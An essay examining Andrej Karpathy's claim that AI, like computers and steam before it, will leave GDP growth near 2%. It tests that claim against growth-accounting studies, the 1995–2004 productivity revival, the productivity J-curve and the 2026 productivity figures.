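# Does past technology's invisibility in GDP growth predict AI's economic path?

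## Karpathy's claim and what it would take for it to be true

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Statisticians correct it for inflation and divide it by population to get GDP per person, the usual measure of how rich a country is. In the United States, GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Electrification, the car, the computer and the internet all arrived in that time, and the average rate hardly moved.

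Artificial intelligence (AI) may be one more item on that list, or it may be an exception, because a machine that can do most human work, including research, differs in kind from a faster calculator. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote AI insiders' forecasts of annual growth ranging from 10% to 100%, the last of which would double the economy every year.

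Andrej Karpathy forecast GDP growth of 2% in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 17 October 2025. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran AI at the carmaker Tesla, so he comes from an industry where much higher forecasts are common.

### The exchange with Patel

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, since a million copies of Karpathy could then do AI research in parallel. Karpathy takes AGI to mean a system that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a human.

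Karpathy said yes, but that it would be "business as usual", because an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades. He traces the automation behind it back hundreds of years. The Industrial Revolution automated physical work, and compilers (programs that turn readable code into machine instructions) automated some of the programmer's work. He places Google Search, code autocomplete and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same continuum because they all help engineers build the next round of tools.

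Karpathy looked for AI in the GDP figures, expecting growth to go up, but couldn't find it. He couldn't find computers or mobile phones either, though he had thought of them as transformative: "GDP is the same exponential." He attributes this to slow diffusion and expects the same of AI. The first iPhone, for example, had no App Store and lacked much else that makes a modern phone useful. He argues that what people remember as a sudden change was a long series of small ones, whose gains averaged out into the existing curve.

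Much of the rest of the interview explains why he expects progress to be slow. Around 2014 he took a near-perfect ride in a self-driving Waymo, and eleven years later he still did not think self-driving was nearly solved. He calls the work in between a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much effort as getting from 99% to 99.9%. In five years at Tesla, his team got through two or three such steps. Even in call centres, which he picks as an easy case, he expects AI to take perhaps 80% of the volume at first, with people handling the rest and supervising.

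The 2% figure is Patel's. Karpathy had said only that the growth rate had stayed roughly constant. Patel asked whether he meant that AI would keep the economy on its 2% path, as the internet had, and Karpathy agreed that he expected "the same pattern". About three minutes earlier, he had also agreed that AI would continue a "hyper-exponential" trend, meaning one whose growth rate rises. The two answers conflict, and it is fairer to hold him to the later one because it answered a more careful question.

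Karpathy's claim is a hunch backed by a look at a chart, and he more or less presented it as one. When Patel objected that AI, unlike earlier technologies, is itself labour, Karpathy replied that computers had been labour too, but said he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another". When Patel said growth did jump in the Industrial Revolution, Karpathy was suspicious of the old records and said he had no strong opinion.

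### Karpathy since the interview

Some of what Karpathy said about AI that October was soon out of date. He thought agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern because "they just don't work", and that fixing them would take about a decade. Five months later, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that Karpathy described himself as being in a "state of psychosis" over what had become possible.

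That same March he gave a coding agent a small language model and left it alone for two days to improve the training code. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a larger model. In May he joined Anthropic to help launch a team that uses Claude, the company's own model, to speed up research on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model gets its core knowledge (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Moll and Imas quote, forecasts growth of 10 to 15% a year, at least five times Karpathy's figure.

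It is unclear whether Karpathy's own number has changed, as he does not appear to have said anything in public about economic growth since the October 2025 interview. His new job is consistent with his old argument, because he had already classed AI that speeds up AI research as business as usual. An 11% saving is also the kind of gain he had in mind when he told Patel that he expected data, hardware and algorithms each to improve by something like 20%, with none of them dominating. The decade he allowed for agents looks too long, at least for coding, but his claim about GDP has to be judged separately.

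### Where the 2% comes from

The 2% figure is annual growth in output per person in the United States alone, since about 1870. Total American GDP grew faster, at a little over 3% a year, because the population was also growing.

Patel spoke of "200, 300 years" of such growth, and the summary published with the episode gives about two and a half centuries. Simple arithmetic shows that this is too long. American GDP per person is now roughly $85,000. If it had grown at 2% a year for 250 years, the average American of the 1770s would have lived on about $600 a year in today's money, little more than half the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If it had grown at that rate for 300 years, the starting figure would have been about $225, which nobody could have survived on.

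Historical estimates are consistent with this. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose reconstructions underlie most long-run comparisons, estimated that American GDP per person grew 1.3% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.8% from 1870 to 1913, and 1.6% from 1913 to 1950. Growth was about 2.5% from 1950 to 1973 and 2.0% over the next quarter-century. In Britain, where industrialisation began, GDP per person grew well under 1% a year for most of the eighteenth century.

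So growth has been steady for about 150 years, but only when averaged over decades. In the Great Depression of the 1930s, American output per person fell by more than a quarter before it recovered. The regularity is still striking, but it comes from one country, which was at or near the technological frontier throughout. Poorer countries that can copy existing technology have grown much faster. Patel mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had decades of growth above 10%.

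### What a steady growth rate can hide

Growth of 2% a year doubles income in 35 years. Someone earning $40,000 gains $800 in the first year, and 35 years later, when they earn $80,000, they gain $1,600. The curve keeps getting steeper even though the growth rate stays the same. Karpathy can therefore say both that the exponential will become "extremely vertical" and that nothing about the pattern will change. Life on the steep part of the curve might feel very strange without any change in the growth rate.

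A technology can affect this curve in two ways. A level effect makes the economy richer once, and raises growth only while the technology spreads. If an invention lifts output by 10% over ten years, growth goes from 2% to about 3% for those ten years and then drops back, though the extra 10% stays. Over a forty-year average, the invention adds only a quarter of a point a year, which is easy to miss on a chart. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. An economy that moves from 2% to 3% for good is about 40% richer after 35 years than it would have been, and twice as rich after 70.

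GDP per person is also an imprecise measure of technological progress, because it depends on how much people work. It equals labour productivity (output per hour worked) multiplied by hours worked per person. It rises without any improvement in technology when more adults take paid jobs, and it can stall despite rapid technological progress when the population ages.

Economists who want to know where growth came from therefore use growth accounting, which rests on one identity:

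output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. The labour share is the rest, which goes to workers. These shares serve as weights because, if firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Total factor productivity (TFP) is whatever remains after the other terms. People often treat it as a measure of technology, but it also includes the effects of better management and errors in the data.

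In a hypothetical economy, output and capital both grow by 3% a year, hours worked grow by 1%, and the capital share is 0.4. Capital contributes 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for TFP. Output per hour grows by 2%, of which 1.2 points come from TFP and 0.8 from each worker having more capital to work with.

We can split the capital term into computers and other capital. If computers earn 2% of national income and the stock of them grows by 25% a year, they contribute half a percentage point to annual growth. Total growth may not rise by that much, because other investment or TFP may have slowed. If the slowdown offsets the contribution from computers, the GDP curve looks the same as it did before them. Karpathy looked at that curve, which cannot distinguish a technology that did nothing from one that made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

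### Three meanings of "you can't find them in GDP"

Karpathy's remark could mean any of the following, in ascending order of strength:

1. **No lasting rise.** Computers may have made the country richer, and may even have sped up growth for a while, but the rate went back to about 2%.

2. **No rise even for a decade.** Growth stayed near 2% all the way through the arrival of computers, with no stretch of faster growth that anyone could attribute to them.

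3. **No contribution.** Growth would have been 2% without computers.

A long enough chart of GDP growth can show whether there was a lasting rise. Ruling out a temporary rise requires averages over shorter periods, preferably of productivity growth, because changes in working hours also affect GDP. The claim that computers contributed nothing is much harder to test. Growth accounting can show that computers added something, but it can't show what would have happened without them, when the same money would have bought other things.

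Karpathy seems to mean that growth did not rise even for a decade, since he looked for a change around the arrival of each technology and saw none. He cannot mean that computers contributed nothing to the economy, because he says that the gains from each technology get averaged into the exponential, and he accepted Patel's wording that the internet *helped* keep growth at 2%.

The choice matters for AI because ten years of growth at 5%, followed by a return to 2%, would still fit the claim of no lasting rise in growth. Yet that decade would be the most dramatic in American economic history outside wartime, and it would leave people permanently a third richer than they would otherwise have been.

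### The premise the forecast needs

Even if Karpathy is right that the growth rate didn't change when computers spread, his forecast for AI also requires that whatever kept growth steady before will do so again. If each new technology contributed something and total growth stayed at 2%, older sources of growth must have faded about as fast as new ones arrived. That could have been luck, or something could have been keeping growth steady.

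Slow diffusion, Karpathy's candidate explanation, is not enough to hide a technology in GDP growth, because it spreads the gain over more years without making it smaller. A technology that doubles output over 35 years adds two percentage points to growth each year. If older sources kept contributing their 2%, growth would be 4%, and the increase would be easy to see. For AI to disappear into the trend, it must spread slowly and its total effect must be fairly small relative to the time it takes, or another source of growth must decline as it arrives.

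Moll and Imas show how far apart those two ideas are. They expect long lags between what AI can do and what it does for output, and they think growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. On slowness they are close to Karpathy. Yet the baseline they find reasonable for that period is 4 to 5%, more than double his. (They are talking about total GDP in advanced economies, but population growth is now far too low in most of those to close the gap.)

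Karpathy and Patel never discussed the size of AI's effect. Karpathy kept returning to the lack of any precedent for a sudden jump in growth, and Patel to the much longer history in which growth rose from almost nothing to 2%. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that such disputes persist because of people's starting beliefs, perhaps more than their beliefs about AI, and the interview fits that description well. Someone who starts from the last 150 years will want a reason to expect change, while someone who starts from the last ten thousand will ask why growth should stop accelerating now. Neither period settles the question, which depends on what was holding growth at 2% and whether AI would leave it in place.

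## How much computers and the internet added to measured growth

The economist Robert Solow, who had pioneered growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote in a 1987 book review that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year from 1920 to 1970, but the pace roughly halved after about 1973, just as firms were filling their offices with computers. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Karpathy's remark about GDP, made 38 years later, is much the same observation.

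### Why early computers could add so little

Much of the paradox disappears once we multiply a type of capital's share of income by its growth rate. Capital that earns 1% of national income and grows by 20% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. If its share later reaches 4%, it adds 0.6 points, even if its growth has slowed to 15%. A new technology can therefore spread quickly for years and add almost nothing to economic growth, because there is so little of it to begin with.

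Oliner and Sichel (2000) made this calculation for the US nonfarm business sector in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. From 1974 to 1990, the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by 31% a year. But hardware accounted for only about 1% of income, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points a year to output growth. Together, hardware, software and communication equipment contributed about half a percentage point of the sector's 3.1% annual growth.

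Nobody can observe the income share of computers directly, so Oliner and Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated it. They assumed that firms earn the same net return on every kind of capital, about 4% in 1997, and added the cost of owning each kind. A personal computer lost about 30% of its value a year to depreciation and another 34% because computer prices kept falling, so a firm had to earn 68 cents a year on every dollar the computer was worth.

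That assumption could be wrong in either direction. If firms bought computers they couldn't use well, the method overstates how much the machines added to output. If computers earned a higher return than other capital, the excess ends up in TFP, where nobody can separate it from other improvements. Oliner and Sichel compared estimates of hardware's contribution to growth, mostly for the late 1990s, that range from slightly below zero to 0.8 percentage points a year. The negative estimate, by their colleague Michael Kiley, subtracts the output lost to the disruption of installing computers.

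### The revival of 1995 to 2004

Solow's remark was out of date within a decade. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 1.6% a year in 1991–95 and by 2.7% a year in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel credited about two-thirds of that rise to information technology. They attributed 0.46 percentage points to firms using far more of it and 0.26 to computer makers and their chip suppliers becoming more efficient.

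The second channel is surprisingly large for such a small industry. Semiconductors made up less than 1% of business output, but Oliner and Sichel inferred from the collapse in chip prices that TFP in chipmaking was growing by 45% a year. That alone added 0.4 points to TFP growth in the whole of nonfarm business. (Only about 60% of it counts towards the computer industry's share, because the other chips went into other products.)

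The same two economists returned to the question with a longer run of data in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). The paper combines the use and production of information technology into a single contribution for each period. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting that contribution.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, nonfarm business (% a year) | Part from information technology (points) | Part from everything else (points) |
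|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Productivity growth ran at double its earlier rate for nine years, then returned to exactly that rate. Information technology directly accounts for about half of the rise, a smaller fraction than Oliner and Sichel found for the late 1990s alone. Most of the other half came from TFP outside the technology industries, which contributed 0.13 points a year before 1995, 0.90 during the revival and 0.06 after it. Computers may well have caused some of that increase too, since shops and warehouses were reorganising around barcodes and databases. If so, the table understates their contribution to the boom.

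The rise in productivity growth is easy to miss in GDP per person, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1974 to 1995 and about 2.3% a year from 1995 to 2004 on the official national accounts. In the earlier period, productivity grew slowly, but women and baby boomers were moving into paid jobs, which raised GDP per person. Productivity growth then picked up sharply, but hours worked per person stopped adding to growth, especially after the 2001 recession. Karpathy did not find computers in the GDP curve partly because GDP also reflects these changes in hours worked.

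### Gordon's case that computing was a smaller wave

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the short revival was the only boost to growth that the computer and the internet could provide. In his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he judges them much less important than the inventions of the late nineteenth century, especially electricity and the internal combustion engine.

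Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, reports that output per hour grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, by 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Rising education and growing capital per hour contributed about the same in all three periods, so almost all of the difference comes from TFP growth. In the book, TFP grows by 1.89% a year in the middle period and by 0.64% after 1970. TFP growth had been about as slow before 1920.

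His explanation is that the earlier inventions changed nearly everything people did, including how they ate, travelled, kept warm, kept clean and survived infancy. He calls computing narrow because progress since 1970 has been rapid in entertainment, communication and information processing but slower in most other things.

Gordon (2016), in *Off Its Pinnacle*, also argues that the effect of computers and the internet on business was a one-time conversion, and he goes through the economy sector by sector. Offices in 1970 relied on typewriters and clerks who retyped documents, and by 2005 they had networked computers and flat screens. Big-box stores had rebuilt their supply chains and put scanners at the checkout. Banks had installed cash machines, though the country still had 97,000 bank branches, many of them empty for much of the day. Once a firm has made these changes, it can't gain by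 making them again. This fits the table above well, though a critic could fairly answer that the gains had only paused when Gordon wrote in 2016.

He expects four "headwinds" to slow the economy further: weaker gains in education, an ageing population, rising inequality and public debt. In his forecast for 2015 to 2040 he starts from productivity growth of 1.38% a year, the average since 1970 with the revival left out. Education takes off 0.18 points, leaving 1.20%, and the retirement of the baby boomers takes off another 0.4. That gives growth of 0.8% a year in GDP per person. (Inequality and debt enter only when he goes on to estimate the disposable income of the typical person, which he expects to grow by 0.3%.)

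Gordon's work therefore only partly supports Karpathy's argument. He agrees that computers did not raise growth permanently, and his figure of 2.11% a year for growth in output per person from 1920 to 2014 matches the familiar trend. But he denies that growth was ever steady. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, puts growth in output per person at 2.46% a year for 1920–70, 1.75% for 1970–2006 and 0.35% for 2006–16. (The later figures count only people aged 16 and over.) He chose endpoint years with similar unemployment rates, so the 2008 financial crisis doesn't explain the last figure in any simple way. A forecast for the next ten or twenty years has to allow for swings of that size.

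Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whom Gordon calls "techno-optimists", reply that the digital revolution still has a long way to go. Electrification is the best precedent for their view. In *Will history repeat itself?* (2013), the economist Chad Syverson showed that productivity growth had followed much the same course in the computer era as it had during electrification. The slowdown after 2004 came at about the same stage as one during electrification, and growth picked up again after that earlier slowdown.

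Byrne and colleagues found some support for this in the price of microprocessors. In the official index, prices had almost stopped falling by 2012, which would mean chips had almost stopped improving. Their own index, which tracked the performance of new chips when they went on sale, fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. They concluded that the revolution was not over, and thought productivity growth of about 2.5% a year was possible if chips kept getting better and other industries used them.

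Gordon was closer to right about the next few years, since productivity growth stayed weak for most of the 2010s. It has been stronger since 2019 but has not matched the revival. The parallel with electricity is also a single case, and many long series probably show a slowdown followed by a recovery.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also reply that GDP misses much of what computing provides, because people pay nothing for search engines or Wikipedia. Gordon accepts that GDP leaves out a great deal, but argues that it left out more before 1970. GDP barely reflected clean running water or the fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950. I think he is right, or at least nobody has shown a modern omission as large as saving a fifth of all babies. Even if free digital services are very valuable, their absence from GDP makes computers harder to find there, as Karpathy said.

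### Steam and the Industrial Revolution

Steam took longer than computers to raise productivity growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much of Britain's power as water until 1830, when engines were still only about 1.5% of the capital stock. Crafts (2003) applied Oliner and Sichel's method to this history in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. A general purpose technology is one used across the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions. He found that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth from 1760 to 1800, and 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830. With the railways, its contribution rose to 0.2 points by mid-century and peaked at about 0.4 in 1850–70.

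Early steam engines were too expensive to run. Watt's burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and high-pressure engines didn't cut this to about 5 pounds until the mid-nineteenth century. Information technology was already contributing more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam did at its peak. Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

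Yet British growth rose while steam was adding only hundredths of a percentage point a year. In Crafts's accounts, total GDP grew by 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. Much of that was population growth, but TFP growth also rose, from zero to 0.3% and then 0.75%. Steam contributed far too little to have caused the first rise in TFP growth. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the whole acceleration in labour productivity to technological change, including the new machines that embodied it, which means no single invention had to be large enough to show up in aggregate growth.

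This is a serious problem for Karpathy's method. An economist in 1830 who looked for the steam engine's effect on British GDP would have found almost none, and would have been badly wrong to infer that growth would continue as before. The economy was already shifting to faster growth through many inventions at once.

Patel made roughly this argument in the interview. He said growth rose from 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution and that AI could produce another such jump. He also said the change "was not magical", because someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have seen one key invention behind it.

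Karpathy's distrust of the old records is fair on the speed of the change. Older estimates showed British TFP growth rising sharply to 1.3% a year in 1800–30, but later research cut that to about 0.3%. Patel's version also makes the change look more sudden than it was. The 0.2% matches a modern estimate of annual growth in British income per person between 1270 and 1700, while the 2% is the American rate after 1870. British income per person grew only a little over 1% a year in the mid-nineteenth century.

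Even allowing for poor records, growth can't always have been about 2%, because that rate would have multiplied British income per person about 5,000 times between 1270 and 1700. Growth must have risen at some point, though when and how fast are uncertain. This one precedent from two centuries ago can show only that such changes are possible, not whether AI resembles the change that raised growth then.

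### How the three readings of Karpathy's remark fare

So far, the spread of computers and the internet has not been followed by a lasting rise in measured growth. Productivity growth after 2004 was no faster than before 1995, and GDP per person grew more slowly.

Karpathy seems to have meant that computers and the internet didn't raise growth even for a decade. That is wrong for productivity and only roughly right for GDP per person. Productivity growth doubled for nine years, as you would expect from a large, temporary level effect. If AI did only as much as computers did, forecasters should still expect a visible boom.

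The view that computers made **no contribution** to growth is the least defensible. Even in the years that puzzled Solow, information technology supplied about half of the growth in output per hour. Crafts cautions that such accounts can't show how the economy would have grown without computers. But everything other than information technology added only 0.8 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1995, whereas output per hour had earlier grown by nearly 3% a year for half a century with hardly any computers. The older sources of growth had therefore shrunk by more than information technology added.

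## How delay and uncounted investment hide a technology

Growth accounts such as Oliner and Sichel's include the computers that firms buy, but they leave out most of the work of making those computers useful. A firm that installs new software also has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and perhaps change who does what. Economists call this intangible investment. It costs money now and yields output later, just as a new warehouse does, but official statistics count it poorly. The accounts may therefore understate how much computing contributed to growth, and may now be understating AI's contribution.

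Reorganisation can take decades. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David, who used this example in 1990 to explain Solow's paradox, found that the change took about a generation. In February 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, drew the same lesson for AI. He expects firms to need retraining, new practices and costly experiments before they get the full benefit.

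### The productivity J-curve

Such a delay also distorts the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that measured productivity growth is likely to be too low at first and too high later.

If a firm's employees build an office, statisticians count it as output, but if they redesign how the company works, statisticians count their hours and no output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the new procedures help the firm make more goods, which statisticians do count. Because the procedures were never recorded as capital, growth accounting attributes the extra goods to total factor productivity.

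A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them build a new ordering process instead. From year 4, everyone is back in their old job, and the process adds $0.5 million a year to output.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers building the process | Counted output ($ million) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
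| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 10.5 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 10.5 | 105 | 100 |

True productivity never changes here. In years 2 and 3 the firm also produced $1 million a year of something nobody counted, and from year 4 it used an extra input worth $0.5 million a year. Officially measured productivity would fall 10% and then jump 17%. A good new technology would raise true productivity as well, but the measurement error would still dip below zero and then rise above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

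For a whole economy, the error in any year is:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (intangible capital's share × its growth) − (intangible investment's share × (its growth − measured TFP growth))

Both shares are fractions of true output, which includes the uncounted investment. The first term is hidden capital's contribution, which is wrongly attributed to TFP, and the second is the output that statisticians miss while firms build that capital.

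Suppose firms put 2% of true output into intangibles for a new technology, and this spending grows by 30% a year. The resulting stock of intangibles earns 1% of output and also grows by 30%, while measured TFP grows by 1%. The error in official growth is then 0.30 − 0.58 percentage points, so official growth is about 0.3 points too low. Some years later, investment is 3% of output but grows by only 3% a year, while the stock earns 3% of output and grows by 8%. The error is now 0.24 − 0.06, so official growth is about 0.2 points too high. Hidden investment can be large without distorting the growth figures much, provided it isn't growing fast.

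### Inferring hidden investment from share prices

Nobody records what firms spend on intangibles, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a company at more than the assets on its books, the difference may be the value of its procedures, training and know-how.

They compared the market values of listed American companies with their assets from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets went with almost exactly one dollar of market value. Each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) went with roughly two, which suggests about one dollar of uncounted assets for each dollar of R&D. They had no similar company data for computers, so they relied on earlier research, which estimated that each dollar of computer capital went with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. They used $10, which implies $9 of uncounted assets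 for each dollar of computer capital.

The correction hardly matters for R&D, because companies have increased that spending steadily for decades and the two errors nearly cancel. Correcting for hardware raises the level of TFP by about 3% by the end of 2016. Correcting for software raises it by more than 12%, because spending on software was still growing faster than other investment. Altogether, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

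Those gaps are large, but the correction to growth depends on how quickly they widen. From 2004 to 2017, the ratio of true to official TFP rose by about 4%, or 0.3 percentage points a year. This raises TFP growth in 2005–2017 from 0.40% a year to 0.71%.

Counting the missing capital makes the slowdown in TFP growth after 2004 larger, increasing it from the official 1.23 points to 1.49. The correction adds about 0.3 points to growth after 2004, but it adds more to growth in 1995–2004, raising it from 1.63% to 2.20%, because firms were building even more uncounted capital during the boom.

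Counting hidden investment makes the boom of 1995–2004 bigger but leaves the years after it weak, so it doesn't reveal a steady acceleration beneath the flat trend. The effect of computers becomes easier to see in the figures, but it still looks like a temporary boost.

The method's main weakness is that share prices reflect more than intangibles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that markets are competitive and prices are correct. But a software company with a monopoly can be worth far more than its assets because it can overcharge its customers, and the method would count the excess as useful capital. It would also count investors' optimism as capital. On 23 July 2026 the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"), although their staff had lost none of their knowledge.

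Swings like that partly average out over fifty years of data, but monopoly profits may not. The results also depend mostly on the nine-to-one ratio, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction. If each dollar of software went with $5 of market value instead of $10, there would be four hidden dollars instead of nine, and the correction would shrink by more than half.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

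The free digital services that Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited against Gordon are a separate problem, because their value may never reach GDP. Economists can estimate what such services are worth by offering people money to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues did this for Facebook in a 2019 working paper on a broader measure they call GDP-B. They found that counting Facebook's benefits to users would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. That is a lot for one website, but growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 percentage points after 2004, so it would take between 14 and 30 new services as valuable as Facebook to make up the difference.

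Syverson reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the American economy would have produced about $3 trillion more a year. The largest estimate he found of the internet's uncounted value was less than a third of that. He also pointed out that productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, and that it did not slow more in those that used or produced the most information technology. The slowdown should have been larger in those countries if uncounted digital benefits explained it. Free services make people better off in ways GDP doesn't count, but they don't explain why computing failed to raise growth permanently.

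### What the figures show for AI

American productivity growth has picked up in the 2020s. In August 2026, Syverson put growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, released on 5 November, show growth at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary a lot, and growth over the whole year was only 2.1%, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is clearly faster than in the 2010s but well below the 3% of the 1995–2004 revival.

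AI probably explains little of the pickup in productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is still small and that the pickup mostly reflects developments that predate generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Syverson also finds that the upturn began too early for AI to have started it, since AI investment was still small in 2022, while Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses at a higher rate during the pandemic. Some of the more recent rise may not be a real improvement. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to tighter immigration policy, which raises average productivity by removing workers from low-productivity sectors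 such as farming and construction.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng that productivity has grown 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that he thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. Spread over six and a half years, that is less than 0.1 points a year. Information technology added almost 0.8 points a year in the period that puzzled Solow.

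AI has had a much more obvious effect through construction. A data centre adds to GDP while builders are putting it up, even if nobody later uses it for anything valuable. Imported chips don't add to GDP, which counts only domestic production. Once the centre is running, it is capital and can raise output per hour like other equipment. We can't tell from either effect whether an accountant or a programmer gets more done with AI. Furman says AI is still mainly a source of demand in the American economy, and Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs.

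TFP growth, which leaves out the contribution of extra equipment, is a better guide to the gains from using AI than labour productivity growth, and it has been much weaker. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that TFP grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. Output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year of TFP data is very noisy, and Syverson sees a pickup in TFP over the longer period since 2022. Still, these figures offer little evidence that AI has already made the economy much more efficient.

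Brynjolfsson disagrees. In a *Financial Times* article in February 2026, he noted that revised figures showed far less hiring in 2025 than officials first reported, although GDP kept growing well. More output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and he estimated that it grew by about 2.7% that year, almost double the average of the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". McAfee (2026), his friend and business partner, quotes this passage in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* and agrees with him.

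Fortune reported both Brynjolfsson's case and the opposing view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who adapted Solow's line to say that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. Growth has also slowed since Brynjolfsson wrote, from his figure of 2.7% to 2.1%, which is not what we should see if the gains from earlier investment were starting to arrive. According to McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author Daniel Rock thinks the figures may reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear in them. That would fit the finding that the pickup began before generative AI spread, but it would make the 2025 figures poor evidence about today's models.

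### Why weak figures settle so little

Even if AI will eventually transform the economy, measured TFP should be weak now, because firms are putting a lot of effort into learning how to use it. Measured TFP should also be weak if AI turns out to be a disappointment. So anyone who looks for AI in today's growth figures and fails to find it, as Karpathy did in 2025, learns very little about which outcome to expect.

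The same reasoning could be used to explain away almost any result. Syverson writes that even persistently slow productivity growth wouldn't show that AI was having no effect, and that official figures can understate a technology's contribution for well over a decade. He and his co-authors estimate that the shortfall for software was still growing in 2017, more than twenty years after it began.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also applied the idea to AI. American GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points a year slower in 2010–17 than in 2000–07, and they calculated that $107 billion of uncounted AI investment would make up the difference for 2017. That is about three or four uncounted dollars for every dollar that companies visibly spent on AI. They found this "not implausible", since computers had seemed to bring far more uncounted investment per dollar. They did not think it could explain much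 of the slowdown in earlier years, when AI spending was much lower. But they also said that AI had changed very few business processes by 2017. If a technology that hardly anyone was using could account for a missing half-point of growth, the same argument could explain almost any shortfall.

The J-curve theory can be tested. The understatement depends on hidden investment growing quickly, so measured TFP growth should rise once firms' spending on AI and the reorganisation around it levels off. If that spending stops growing and measured TFP stays flat for several more years, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation for the missing growth.

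Firms and industries that adopted AI early should also improve first, and there is already some evidence of this. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Syverson compared sectors across the economy and found that productivity growth had sped up more in those using more AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. The link more than doubles if he leaves out retail, where growth sped up a lot with little AI, though he admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

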